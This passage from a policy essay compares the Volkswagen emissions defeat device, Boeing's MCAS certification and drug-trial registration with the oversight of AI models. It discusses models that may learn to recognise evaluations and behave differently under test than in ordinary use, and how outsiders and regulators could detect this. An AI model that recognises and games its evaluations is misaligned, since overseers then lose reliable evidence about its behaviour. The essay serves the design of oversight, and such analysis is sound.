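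Thompson and colleagues (2014) reported the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and the other emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens passed the official test in the laboratory of California's air regulator, so they behaved differently there than on the road. Three cars are too few to estimate a whole fleet's emissions, but the excess was too large to be ordinary variation.

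The measurements did not show the cause, and here Volkswagen's know-how did help the company. For more than a year, it blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and it recalled cars for a software update. Officials could not easily refute an explanation about an engine they had not designed. California's regulator tested the cars again and found the update had not solved the problem. The federal and Californian authorities then said they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels without a satisfactory explanation.

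Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that its software detected official tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned on the full emission controls only during those tests. About 482,000 cars in the United States had the software, and about 11 million worldwide. American law already required carmakers to describe any device that weakened emission controls in normal driving, but Volkswagen had left this one out of its applications. The road test revealed a problem that the disclosure rule had not, and the threat to withhold approval led Volkswagen to explain it.

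Outsiders could eventually study the mechanism too. For *How They Did It* (2017), Contag and colleagues obtained 926 versions of diesel engine software and wrote a program to search for code that recognised the official test. They found likely examples in 406 versions. Unlike officials in 2014, they knew what to look for.

### What carries over to AI

The Volkswagen case is the closest parallel to a model that recognises evaluations. A regulator can respond in the same way, by measuring behaviour in ordinary use. Outsiders can do some of this with a public model by sending it requests that look like a customer's. For a model that a developer uses only internally, the nearest equivalent is the developer's own logs, which outsiders can see only if the developer discloses them. Outside testing can therefore replace disclosure only for public models.

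A second difference is that Volkswagen's engineers wrote the code that detected the test, whereas a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company intending it or knowing how it does so. Somebody at Volkswagen could therefore confess to the code, and researchers could find it. Threatening to block the model's release could make the developer investigate, but might not produce an explanation.

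Officials also had agreed measures in the older cases. The law limited nitrogen oxides in grams per mile. Psychiatrists scored depression on standard questionnaires. These were crude, but a company had to choose its measure before seeing the results. For frontier models, a few harms are about as easy to count, such as break-ins to outside computers or correct answers to questions about making a weapon. A tendency to deceive has no agreed measure, so outsiders could not show how far a model exceeded a limit.

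Drugs and cars also stay largely fixed after approval. A company that wants to change a drug's formula must tell the FDA, and a carmaker's certificate covers a particular design. AI developers often change a model after release, through further training, new instructions or access to new tools, so a test result can be out of date within weeks. The MAX is a better comparison here, because Boeing expanded MCAS during certification without updating the paperwork to match.

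Boeing's staff chose how to describe the software, and SB 53 similarly lets developers decide which changes to a model are important enough to report. Rules could instead require notice of specific changes that are easy to recognise. If the FAA had required notice of any increase in how far software could move the stabiliser, Boeing would have had to report the change from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, whatever it called the system. An AI rule could require notice when a developer lets a model work unsupervised for longer or gives it access to more of the company's computers. Such a list would miss some dangerous changes, and legislators would have to revise it.

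In 2017 the FAA had the blocking power that Amodei wants an AI regulator to have, but it certified the MAX because the staff who might have objected did not know about the redesign or the simulator test. Blocking power was useful against Volkswagen because officials already had measurements that the company could not explain.

Trial registration may be the easiest practice to copy. A developer would file the purpose, method and pass mark of each important safety test before running it, and report the result whatever it was. This would partly answer Anthropic's 2024 objection that nobody can list every test before a training run begins, because drug companies register each trial as they plan it, not all of them at the start. If the register covered only tests that a developer will cite as evidence of safety, engineers would not have to register the thousands of minor checks they run every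 day.

A register of AI safety tests would be easier to evade than a register of drug trials. A safety test on a model can take minutes, so a developer could run one privately, adjust it until the model passed, and only then register it. A drug company would find that much harder, because a trial takes months and needs hundreds of patients, and the hospitals, patients and ethics committees involved would know about any earlier trial. An AI register would therefore need someone with access to the developer's logs to check for unregistered tests.
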